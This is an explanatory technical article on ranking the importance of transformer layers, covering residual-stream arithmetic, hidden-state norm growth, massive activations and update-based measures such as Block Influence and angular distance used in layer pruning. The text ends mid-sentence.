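# Ranking the importance of transformer layers in language models: hidden-state norms, update size and depth

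## How a layer changes the hidden state, and what importance can mean

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different learned weights. Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and the 13-billion-parameter version has 40. Researchers rank layers by importance, most often to delete the ones a model can do without, and sometimes to learn which part of the model does what.

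The most direct way to rank layers is to switch off each one in turn and measure how much worse the model becomes. Methods that need less computation use only the vectors that pass between layers, or only a layer's position in the stack. Layers near the input are called "shallow" and layers near the output "deep". The claim that shallow layers matter more comes up throughout this literature, and whether it holds depends a good deal on what "matter" means.

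### One token's path through the model

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a learned table. In Llama 2 7B, this vector has 4,096 entries. The model keeps one vector per token, and each layer changes it. A token's vector at a given point between layers is called a hidden state.

Each layer has two sublayers. The first is attention, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as moving information from one token's vector to another's. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, then works on each token separately. In the text "The capital of France is", attention at the last word might bring in information from the position of "France", and the MLP might turn the result into something closer to "Paris".

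Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ in four steps:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state that enters the layer, $h_{l+1}$ is the one that leaves it, and Norm is a rescaling step. Both sublayers add to the vector and neither replaces it. Putting the two additions together gives the layer's update:

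$$u_l = a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$$

Subtracting the hidden state before a layer from the hidden state after it gives the layer's update, so measuring the update doesn't require looking inside the layer.

Applying the same equation to every layer from the bottom up gives $h_l = h_0 + u_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_{l-1}$, where $h_0$ is the embedding. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer's update cancels it.

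After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

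Engineers call this design pre-norm because it normalizes the input to each sublayer but not the stream itself. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning it normalized the sum after every addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves that post-norm models start training with large gradients near the output, which makes a high learning rate unstable at first, while gradients in pre-norm models are well-behaved at the start. Pre-norm became the usual choice, and most of the ranking methods discussed here assume it.

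Some of the newest models no longer fit the equations exactly. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists several from November 2026. Tencent's Hy4 carries four parallel streams per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses attention residuals, which combine earlier outputs with learned weights instead of giving every update a weight of one (*Loopback Transformer*, 2026). GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so deleting one of those layers would remove two steps of computation. Ranking methods that assume the plain sum need some rethinking before they can be applied to such models.

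### Length, direction and normalization

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the hidden state $h = (3, 4, 0, 0)$ has norm $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a layer adds $(0, 0, 5, 0)$ to the toy hidden state $(3, 4, 0, 0)$. The output is $(3, 4, 5, 0)$, with norm 7.07, and its cosine similarity with the input is $25 / (5 \times 7.07) = 0.71$, an angle of 45 degrees. If the layer adds $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ instead, the update is just as long, but the output is $(6, 8, 0, 0)$. This doubles the length of the hidden state without changing its direction, so the cosine similarity is 1.

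Many current models normalize with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a simpler form of the older LayerNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

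where $d$ is the number of entries and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ the root mean square is 2.5, and with all gains at 1 the result is $(1.2, 1.6, 0, 0)$. For a vector ten times as long, $(30, 40, 0, 0)$, the root mean square is 25 and the result is again $(1.2, 1.6, 0, 0)$. Multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the divisor by the same number, and the two cancel. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only for vectors close to zero.) LayerNorm subtracts the average entry first and divides by the standard deviation, and the same cancellation holds.

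The next sublayer therefore receives no information about the hidden state's length, only about its direction. RMSNorm preserves that direction until it applies the gain, which stretches some entries more than others and so turns the vector. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured average turns of between 11 and 53 degrees, depending on the model and the sublayer. Two hidden states that point the same way still give the same normalized vector, whatever their lengths.

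The hidden state's length still affects how far an update turns it, because a sublayer adds its output to the unnormalized stream. The update $(0, 0, 5, 0)$ turns $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ by 45 degrees but turns $(30, 40, 0, 0)$ by less than 6 degrees. Length also matters during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, note that the gradient passing back through a normalization step shrinks as the hidden state grows, so a magnitude that hardly affects the model's forward computation can still affect how it learns.

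The hidden-state norm is therefore an odd measure of importance. No later sublayer has direct access to it, so if ranking layers by norm works, the norm must be a proxy for something else.

### Four things that "important" can mean

The sense of importance that takes the least compute to measure is how much a layer changes the hidden state. Running the model once over a sample of text, called the calibration text, gives the input and output of every layer. These are enough to compute the update ratio $\lVert u_l \rVert / \lVert h_l \rVert$, the relative magnitude $\lVert u_l \rVert / \lVert h_{l+1} \rVert$, and Block Influence (BI), which is one minus the average cosine similarity between input and output. For the toy layer that added $(0, 0, 5, 0)$, they are 1, 0.71 and 0.29. The sample can be small. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) computes the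 update ratio and the cosine similarity on 512 tokens. Someone compressing a model can use these measures to quickly shortlist layers to delete, and someone designing one can use them as a first check on whether the deep layers do much. But the size of a change is only loosely related to its usefulness, because a large update may lie in directions that don't affect the rest of the model, while a small one may determine which of two candidate tokens the model predicts.

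Removal damage is the drop in performance when one layer is removed and its input passes on unchanged, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$. This is possible because the residual stream carries the input past the removed layer. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity Necessity and defines it as the model's loss without the layer minus its loss with the layer. Performance can also be measured by accuracy on a test or by perplexity.

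Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss on next-token prediction. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave three such tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A model that always split its probability evenly among four tokens, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity. If removing a layer halves all three probabilities, perplexity rises to 8.

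For compression, the damage from removing a layer is close to what we want to measure. It is a less clean measure of what the layer contributes, because the later layers now receive inputs unlike any in training, and some of the damage may come from how they process those inputs. It also describes only one deletion at a time. Suppose two layers do the same job, and a model scores 60 points above guessing with either or both of them, but only at the level of guessing with neither. Removing either layer alone doesn't lower the score, but removing both loses all 60 points.

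Averaging over combinations of layers deals with this case. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, treat parts of the model as the players and its performance as the winnings:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

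$N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $S$ is any set of players that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the performance with only the players in $S$ switched on. The fraction weights each set so that the result is the average gain from adding $i$ when the players join in random order. In the example of the two duplicate layers, each adds 60 points if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 30.

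Calculating exact Shapley values is impractical for real models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, count about 4.3 billion combinations for 32 layers, so they switch layers on and off only within a small window around the one they are scoring. Zhang and colleagues, who treat attention and MLP sublayers as separate players, remove at most four at a time. Both estimates average over nearly complete models, so they are probably closer to the damage caused by removing a layer than the Shapley formula suggests.

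The two papers also use Shapley values for different purposes. Sun and colleagues use them to decide how many individual weights to remove from each layer, removing the fewest from the layers with the highest values. Zhang and colleagues want to interpret the model, and they also measure the damage from removing a layer because an average over combinations of layers doesn't show the effect of removing a particular one.

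Interpretability researchers often want something more specific still: which later computations use what a layer produced. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt through the model and record every update, then run it again with layer $s$ skipped. For each later layer $l$ they compute

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

where $\bar u_l$ is the update in the second run. They take the maximum over tokens and prompts, reasoning that a deep layer may need an earlier result only on rare occasions. To isolate the effect on later tokens, they skip the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measure only after it. They also test for direct use, by subtracting layer $s$'s update from the input of one later layer and recomputing that layer alone. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further variant, which removes a layer while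 the model processes the prompt and restores it while the model writes its answer. The results bear on model design too, since layers that make no use of one another's output could in principle run side by side instead of in sequence.

A ranking can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another, and the model's structure guarantees this for the last layer. It has no effect on later layers because none follow it. Its output for one token can reach the hidden states of later tokens only through the word the model chooses, because attention reads what enters a layer and not what leaves it. Yet every prediction passes through the last layer, and deleting it could do serious damage. Abbes and colleagues add a meaning outside the four senses. For people who fine-tune a model (train it further on a new task), the important layers may be those whose weights change most, and a list of layers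 that are safe to delete does not show which layers to train.

People who compress models mostly want to know how much damage removing several layers together would do, but they cannot test every combination, because there are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers from 32. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of choosing which layers to remove, including hidden-state norm, relative magnitude, position, and BI, the measure it proposes. The comparison raises the question of whether any measurement of the hidden states identifies the expendable layers better than counting from the input.

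## Ranking layers by hidden-state norm or by position

Ranking layers by position, counting from the input, requires no measurement, so it is the baseline that any other ranking has to beat. Ranking by hidden-state norm requires running the model on some text, and in many models it gives the same order as position because the norm tends to rise from one layer to the next. It's less clear whether a rising norm is evidence that deep layers are more important or less important.

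### Recording the norms

The first step is to choose a calibration text. The next is to run the model over it, keep every token's hidden state at each boundary between layers, compute the norms and average them over tokens:

$$\bar n_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_{l,t} \rVert$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at the input to layer $l$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A 32-layer model has 33 boundaries, including the one after the embedding. The text can be ordinary prose. Men and colleagues used PG19, a collection of books. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text.

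Some researchers plot the root mean square of the entries instead of the norm. The norm is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger, which is 40 times for a model with $d = 1{,}600$ entries per vector, so the choice doesn't affect the order of the layers.

The Transformers library returns the embedding output followed by the output of each layer, but some models normalize or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs*. The last recorded entry may therefore come before or after the final normalization, depending on the model. Modular's library offers the normalized states as a separate option.

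Measuring the last layer's hidden-state norm after the final normalization can move that layer from one end of the ranking to the other. RMSNorm scales every vector of 4,096 entries to a norm of 64 before applying the gain. If the average norm had reached 150 by then, the curve would appear to drop sharply at the last layer, even though the normalization caused the drop. Recording the layer's output directly, before the final normalization, avoids this.

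### Tokens with massive activations

A few tokens have hidden states with norms so large that they can distort the average. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* defines a massive activation as a hidden-state entry whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries that the model produced for a short sentence at one boundary were massive activations.

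They also occur in predictable places. In Llama 2 7B they occupy two fixed coordinates of the vector, on the first token and on the first period or line break. In Llama 2 13B they occur only on the first token, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur on words such as "and" and "of". Many models start every text with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. According to *the curious case of the bos token*, activations on this token in GPT2-small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 are typically about a hundred times larger than those at later positions.

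The norm of such a token rises abruptly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early sublayers add the extreme values, the middle layers barely change them, and one or more late sublayers cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second layer creates the extreme values and the MLP of the 31st cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the seventh layer creates them and the last two cancel them.

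Suppose a calibration text has 128 tokens. Just before the cancellation, the first token has norm 3,000, about what the two largest entries in Llama 2 7B give together, and the other 127 have norm 50. The mean is 73. If the next layer raises the norm of the ordinary tokens to 60 and cuts the first token's norm to 60, the mean falls to 60, even though 127 of the 128 norms rose. The median rises from 50 to 60. With 4,096 tokens the mean would rise too, from about 51 to 60, because the first token distorts the mean less in a longer text.

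The usual remedy for massive activations is to drop the first token. This is enough for Llama 2 13B but not for Llama 2 7B, where a period can also carry them. McClendon and colleagues found that the position of the token with the largest activations varied between training runs, so they searched for it instead of assuming it came first. Taking the median over tokens makes this search unnecessary. Padding tokens, which bring short texts in a batch up to equal length, should also be dropped.

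The model needs its massive activations, but their values hardly depend on the text. In the 2024 study, setting four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B made perplexity infinite, while setting them to their average values left it at 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An average dominated by massive activations therefore mostly describes the few layers that add and remove these nearly constant values.

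Models differ enough that the largest activation at each layer is worth plotting before averaging anything. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, several upward steps in the middle of Falcon 2 11B, and a jump at the last layer of Gemma 7B. It also notes that activations in Gemma 3 can exceed the range of the 16-bit number format float16 and become infinite. A single infinity makes the mean norm infinite, so such a model needs a format with a wider range.

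### How fast the norm grows

In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner ran dozens of short prompts through GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and plotted the hidden-state norm at every layer. The norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those 36 layers, the hidden state became almost five times as long ($1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$).

The norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers in most of the other models Heimersheim and Turner tried, and it grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models. But in some models from the research group EleutherAI, whose families include GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm fell in the later layers. The first token was an exception throughout. Its norm rose sharply, levelled off and dropped near the end, and they left it out of their averages.

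Newer measurements also show growth, sometimes much steeper. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean norm in Llama 3.2 1B rises about 100-fold, from 9.26 to 941.86. The paper gives the second figure for "layer 31", but the model has only 16 layers, so the index probably counts sublayers. If the mean includes the first token, part of the rise comes from the massive activations. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained standard models and an alternative design that limits norm growth. The standard models reached norms up to 120 times as large.

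The arithmetic of adding vectors explains part of this. For a layer with input $h_l$ and update $u_l$,

$$\lVert h_{l+1} \rVert^2 = \lVert h_l \rVert^2 + 2\, h_l \cdot u_l + \lVert u_l \rVert^2.$$

If a layer adds an update of norm 30 to an input of norm 100, the output has norm 130 when the two point the same way, 104.4 when they are perpendicular, and 70 when they point in opposite directions. The norm falls only when the cosine similarity between input and update is below $-\lVert u_l \rVert / (2 \lVert h_l \rVert)$, which is −0.15 here. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so we should expect the norm to grow unless the layer systematically subtracts from its input.

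*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) makes the simpler argument that the norm grows because each block adds to a stream that is never normalized. This is generally true, but some of the EleutherAI models are exceptions.

Heimersheim and Turner also proved a bound that links growth to the size of the update. The length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths, so if $g = \lVert h_{l+1} \rVert / \lVert h_l \rVert$ is the growth factor of a layer, then

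$$g - 1 \le \frac{\lVert a_l \rVert + \lVert m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

where $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. With $g = 1.045$, the two outputs together must measure at least 4.5 percent of the input's length. They could measure far more. An update at right angles to the stream would need about 30 percent of its length to produce the same growth, since $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 0.30$.

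Heimersheim and Turner added up the sizes of the sublayer outputs they had measured in GPT2-XL. Treating each output as perpendicular to the residual stream gave much less growth in the norm than they observed, and treating it as parallel gave much more. The updates therefore point partly along the existing stream. That part of an update lengthens the hidden state without changing its direction, so some of the growth in the norm is a change that the next sublayer's normalization removes.

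### Why the updates grow too

Constant growth of 4.5 percent is odd in a pre-norm model because every sublayer receives a normalized input. Yet the sublayer outputs in GPT2-XL get longer with depth at about the same rate as the residual stream. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. The weights of later layers might produce larger outputs, or the inputs might change with depth in a way that normalization does not remove, for example by combining more features, and so produce larger outputs.

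For attention, they measured the matrices that turn a token's normalized vector into what each attention head adds to the stream. (A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel, and GPT2-XL has 25 per layer.) The size of these matrices grew with depth at roughly the same rate as the attention output. For the MLPs, they fed the same kind of random, normalized vector to every layer, so the inputs carried no information about depth. The outputs still grew at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. Both results support the explanation that the growth comes from larger weights in later layers.

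The account has acknowledged gaps. Random vectors produced much larger MLP outputs than real text did and activated about four times as many neurons. No single MLP weight matrix grew at the expected rate. Part of the increase came instead from the share of active neurons, which rose exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20.

They favor the explanation that training leads to such weights because overshadowing old information is easier than erasing it. To erase a vector $v$ from the stream, a layer has to add exactly $-v$. But if the layer's normalized input contains 0.5 of some feature, the stream itself might contain 5 or 50, depending on the length that normalization removed. Subtracting 5 from 50 leaves most of the feature in place. If each new addition is a few percent larger than the last, old information fades even though no layer has access to the length.

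This is plausible but untested. The falling norms in some models suggest that layers can cancel old information at least sometimes. Late sublayers also cancel massive activations, though that may be easy because those values are nearly the same for every text, so a fixed subtraction works. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also discourages outputs from growing, though many training setups don't apply it to the normalization gains.

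### What a longer hidden state says about a layer

Suppose that the hidden-state norm rises at every layer. One could use this curve to argue for opposite rankings. One argument is that the deep layers are more important, because the norm can't grow unless layers add to the residual stream, and the deep layers add the most. The other is that they are less important, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long hidden state less than that of a short one.

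Men and colleagues treat layers with larger hidden-state norms as less important. They define two rankings by position. In the sequential ranking, shallow layers are the least important, so they delete layer 0 first, then layer 1, and so on. The reverse-order ranking starts from the last layer and works back. They call it "Norm/Reverse-order" because in their measurements the hidden-state norm gives the same order. Treating smaller norms as less important would therefore give the sequential ranking, although they don't present it that way. If 9 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers are deleted, the sequential ranking removes layers 0 to 8 and the reverse-order ranking removes layers 23 to 31, counting from 0.

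An appendix to *ShortGPT* gives a reason for this choice. In a randomly initialized pre-norm model, the hidden-state norm grows roughly as the square root of the number of layers passed, while update size stays about the same. An update half the size of the norm after 4 layers would be a fifth of it after 25. Figliolia and Millidge argue that something similar continues in trained models and regard it as a waste of the deep layers' capacity.

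The argument is weakest in moving from random to trained weights. Under square-root growth, the stream gains about 12 percent in length between layers 4 and 5, but only 2 percent between layers 25 and 26. GPT2-XL's stream kept growing at about 4.5 percent per layer through most of its depth. By the bound above, its updates over that stretch were at least about 4.5 percent of the stream's length, and their relative size may have stayed the same. So a rising norm doesn't imply that the deep layers change their input less. A falling growth rate would be somewhat better evidence, but the growth rate also depends on the angle between the update and the stream.

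The problem is that the norm measures the accumulated sum, not any one layer's contribution. For example, suppose the hidden state starts at $(3, 4, 0, 0)$, which has norm 5. If the first layer adds $(0, 0, 12, 0)$ and the second adds $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, the norm goes from 5 to 13 to 13.04. If the two updates are swapped, it goes from 5 to 5.10 to 13.04. The second layer's output has the larger norm in both cases, so ranking by norm gives the same order even though a different layer made the larger update.

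The increase in norm from layer to layer would separate those two cases, but it fails in others. For example, a layer that turned $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ into $(0, 0, 5, 0)$ would replace the vector's entire contents without changing its length.

The length of a hidden state may not hold much information of its own. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) trained probes, simple linear maps that recover the grammatical links between words, on the hidden states of a pre-norm model. The best probe recovered 77.6 percent of the links from the raw states and 77.4 percent from the normalized ones.

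### When norm and position disagree

If the average norm rises at every layer, ranking by norm adds nothing to ranking by position, and there is no need to run the model. The two separate when the curve bends. Take a five-layer model whose outputs have average norms of 10, 14, 20, 17 and 15:

| Ranking | Order of deletion if the norm always rises | Order of deletion for norms 10, 14, 20, 17, 15 |
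|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Shortest output first | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 4, 3, 2 |
| Reverse-order | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Longest output first | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1, 0 |

With the bent curve, a ranking that deletes the layer with the largest output norm first begins in the middle of the model. Some of the EleutherAI models could produce this pattern, as could including the first token of a short text in the mean or using a last hidden state that the library has already normalized. In the last two cases, the disagreement comes from the measurement rather than the layers. On a plateau, where neighboring layers have almost equal norms, small differences between calibration texts can determine the order.

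In a post-norm model, normalization keeps the hidden-state norm within bounds, so there may be no steady rise across layers to rank them by.

Anyone who reports a ranking by norm should therefore say whether they treated a larger norm as more or less important, and whether the resulting order differs from ranking by position. If the two orders are the same, good results support deleting layers from the end of the model but don't show that the norm adds anything. The evidence for deleting from the end is also mixed. Men and colleagues found that this order did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and relatively poorly on perplexity.

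### The effective layer horizon

As the norm grows, an early layer's update also makes up a smaller and smaller part of the stream. Turner gives an example in which the stream starts with norm 100 and grows by 5 percent per layer, and the MLP in layer 0 adds a vector of norm 5. Thirty layers later the stream has norm 432, so the vector's norm is 1.2 percent of the stream's, down from 5 percent.

This led Turner to ask how far back a layer's useful input goes. Suppose each layer receives only what the previous $k$ layers added. The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ for which the model's outputs or abilities stay qualitatively the same. Turner wrote that slower norm growth probably lowers the horizon. The example above seems to imply the opposite, because old updates would keep more of their share under slower growth and could stay useful for longer.

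Joseph Miller ran the experiment on GPT2-XL by limiting what each sublayer could read. With the shortest horizons, the loss was close to 9, against 3.14 for the intact model. It fell as the horizon lengthened, most steeply between about 10 and 25, and then approached the normal value. GPT2-small seemed too small to show the effect. The curve probably understates how useful old updates are, because a layer near the input already receives everything that came before it and is unaffected by a longer horizon, so long horizons test only the deepest layers.

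Shallow layers can be indispensable even if only nearby layers use their output directly. Their shrinking share, taken alone, would suggest that they matter less, contrary to the reverse-order ranking, but it doesn't account for indirect dependence. If layer 20 uses what layer 5 added and layer 35 uses what layer 20 added, layer 35 depends on layer 5 even if it doesn't need layer 5's original vector. Deleting layer 5 would break this chain, while hiding its old output from layer 35 would not. Even a direct contribution of 1 percent may be enough if a later layer's weights respond strongly to that direction.

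## Ranking layers by how much they change their input

Comparing a layer's output with its input can isolate what that layer did, whereas a hidden state's norm also depends on everything the earlier layers added. Researchers make this comparison with several formulas, which can rank the same layers differently.

### Four measures of change

For a token with input $h$ and update $u$, the update ratio $r$ and the relative magnitude $\rho$ compare lengths:

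$$r = \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{\lVert h + u \rVert}$$

BI and angular distance compare directions:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \cos(h, h+u), \qquad d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\bigl(\cos(h, h+u)\bigr)$$

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) used angular distance to choose which layers to remove. Angular distance is the angle between input and output divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 45 degrees gives an angular distance of 0.25 and a BI of 0.29. All four measures are zero for a layer that returns its input unchanged. To rank layers, researchers average one of these measures over a calibration text and treat the layers with the lowest averages as the least important.

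*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls BI the "cosine-similarity score", and some papers call the update ratio the "residual ratio".

The same update changes a long hidden state less than a short one, so the update's length alone is a simpler but biased measure. *PDTrim* (2025) found that hidden-state norms rise with depth in Qwen2.5 7B and warns that plain Euclidean distance is therefore smaller in shallow layers. Dividing by the hidden state's length, or comparing only the directions of the hidden states before and after the layer, removes this bias.

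### The origin of relative magnitude

Men and colleagues credit relative magnitude to *Weight Subcloning*, by Samragh, Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple (2023), who used it for a different purpose. They wanted to train a small model faster by starting from the weights of a larger one. In their language experiment, the larger model was GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, and the smaller one had 24, like GPT-2 Medium, so they had to choose 12 layers to leave out.

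They plotted relative magnitude in GPT models and in vision transformers, which process images, and it was lowest in the middle layers. They then removed single layers, or ran them twice, without further training. Running a layer twice is a way to start a deeper model from a shallower one, and it should do little harm if the layer's update is small. The loss increased least when the layer came from the middle. They recommended removing layers from the middle, whereas the reverse-order ranking would start elsewhere.

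Starting from the larger model's weights made training about four times as fast as starting from random ones. This is weak evidence for ranking layers by relative magnitude, because the comparison was with random weights, not with a different choice of 12 layers. The method also selected which entries of the hidden state to keep, shortening it from 1,280 entries to 1,024.

Anyone who implements relative magnitude from *ShortGPT* should know that the formula there differs from the original. *ShortGPT* has

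$$\left\lVert \frac{f(x)}{x + f(x)} \right\rVert$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $f(x)$ its update. This is the norm of one vector divided by another, which has no standard meaning. Dividing entry by entry fails even for the toy layer that added $(0, 0, 5, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 0, 0)$, because the last entry is 0/0. In a real hidden state, a few output entries close to zero could dominate the result. *Weight Subcloning* has $\lVert f(x) \rVert / \lVert x + f(x) \rVert$, a ratio of two lengths, and Men and colleagues almost certainly computed this too. Their plot of relative magnitude runs from 0 to 1. If each of Llama 2 7B's 4,096 entries changed by 10 percent of its final value, the entry-by-entry version would give $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$.

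### How the direction of an update affects the measures

Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the update and the input. The squared length of the output and its dot product with the input are

$$\lVert h + u \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 \,(1 + 2r\cos\varphi + r^2), \qquad h \cdot (h + u) = \lVert h \rVert^2 \,(1 + r\cos\varphi)$$

Putting these into the definitions gives

$$\cos(h, h+u) = \frac{1 + r\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\varphi + r^2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\varphi + r^2}}$$

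All four measures therefore depend on only two numbers, the size of the update relative to the input and the angle between them. Here are the results for an update 30 percent as long as its input:

| Direction of the update | Output length (input = 1) | Update ratio | Relative magnitude | BI | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the input | 1.044 | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.042 | 0.093 |
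| Same as the input (strengthening) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.231 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite to the input (opposing) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 |

The update ratio is the same in all three cases because it does not depend on the direction of the change. BI and angular distance are zero for any change that only lengthens or shortens the hidden state. Relative magnitude depends on direction, but it is highest for the opposing update, even though only the update at right angles changes the normalized vector that the next sublayer receives.

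Men and colleagues prefer BI for this reason, and it is a good one. But a layer with a BI of zero can still matter. Suppose a layer doubles $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ to $(6, 8, 0, 0)$, and the next layer adds $(0, 0, 5, 0)$. The second update turns the hidden state by 27 degrees. Without the first layer, the second would receive the same normalized input and add the same vector, but to a hidden state half as long, so the turn would be 45 degrees. Removing a layer that only rescales its input thus changes the size of every later update relative to the hidden state.

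*FinerCut* (2024) raises a related objection to using angular distance to compare a pruned model's outputs with the original's. Angular distance ignores the length of the output vector, but length affects the predicted probabilities if the outputs are the scores before the softmax. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first token a probability of 0.67, while scores of 4, 2 and 0 point in the same direction but give it 0.87.

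### Updates in real models

Real updates usually mix the three cases. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) splits each update into a parallel part, which rescales the input, and an orthogonal part, which turns it. In two Qwen3 models, the parallel part was substantial at all three depths sampled, so BI, which doesn't measure rescaling, misses a real share of what layers do.

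The parallel part also affects how far the orthogonal part turns the hidden state. If the orthogonal part is 0.3 times the input's length, BI is 0.026 with a parallel part of +0.3 and 0.081 with a parallel part of −0.3. The second value is about three times as large because the negative parallel part shrinks the hidden state along the input's direction, so the same orthogonal part turns it further. BI therefore does reflect opposition to the input, as long as the layer also adds an orthogonal part.

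Csordás and colleagues interpret a positive $\cos\varphi$ as a layer strengthening features already in the stream, a value near zero as writing new features, and a negative value as erasing existing ones. They add that this interpretation is rough, since features may overlap, and the cosine would show only the erasure if a layer erased one feature while writing another. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) measured the cosine in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across the layers, it went from positive to negative and back to positive. In the largest base model, the final switch to positive came roughly 70 percent of the way through the 64 layers.

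This pattern affects the rankings. Suppose an earlier layer and a later one both have an update ratio of 0.3, but $\cos\varphi$ is $-0.3$ in the earlier layer and $+0.3$ in the later one. Relative magnitude is then 0.314 for the earlier layer and 0.266 for the later one, and BI is 0.046 and 0.033, respectively. The earlier layer ranks higher on both measures even though the updates are equally large relative to their inputs. Some of the importance of shallower layers under these measures may therefore come from the direction of their updates rather than their size.

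### Averaging over tokens

For one token, BI and angular distance always put layers in the same order, because both rise with the angle. Their averages can disagree. If layer A turns two tokens by 20 degrees each, and layer B turns one by 36 degrees and the other not at all, the average angle is larger for A (20 degrees against 18). Average BI is larger for B (0.095 against 0.060). The reason is that for small updates

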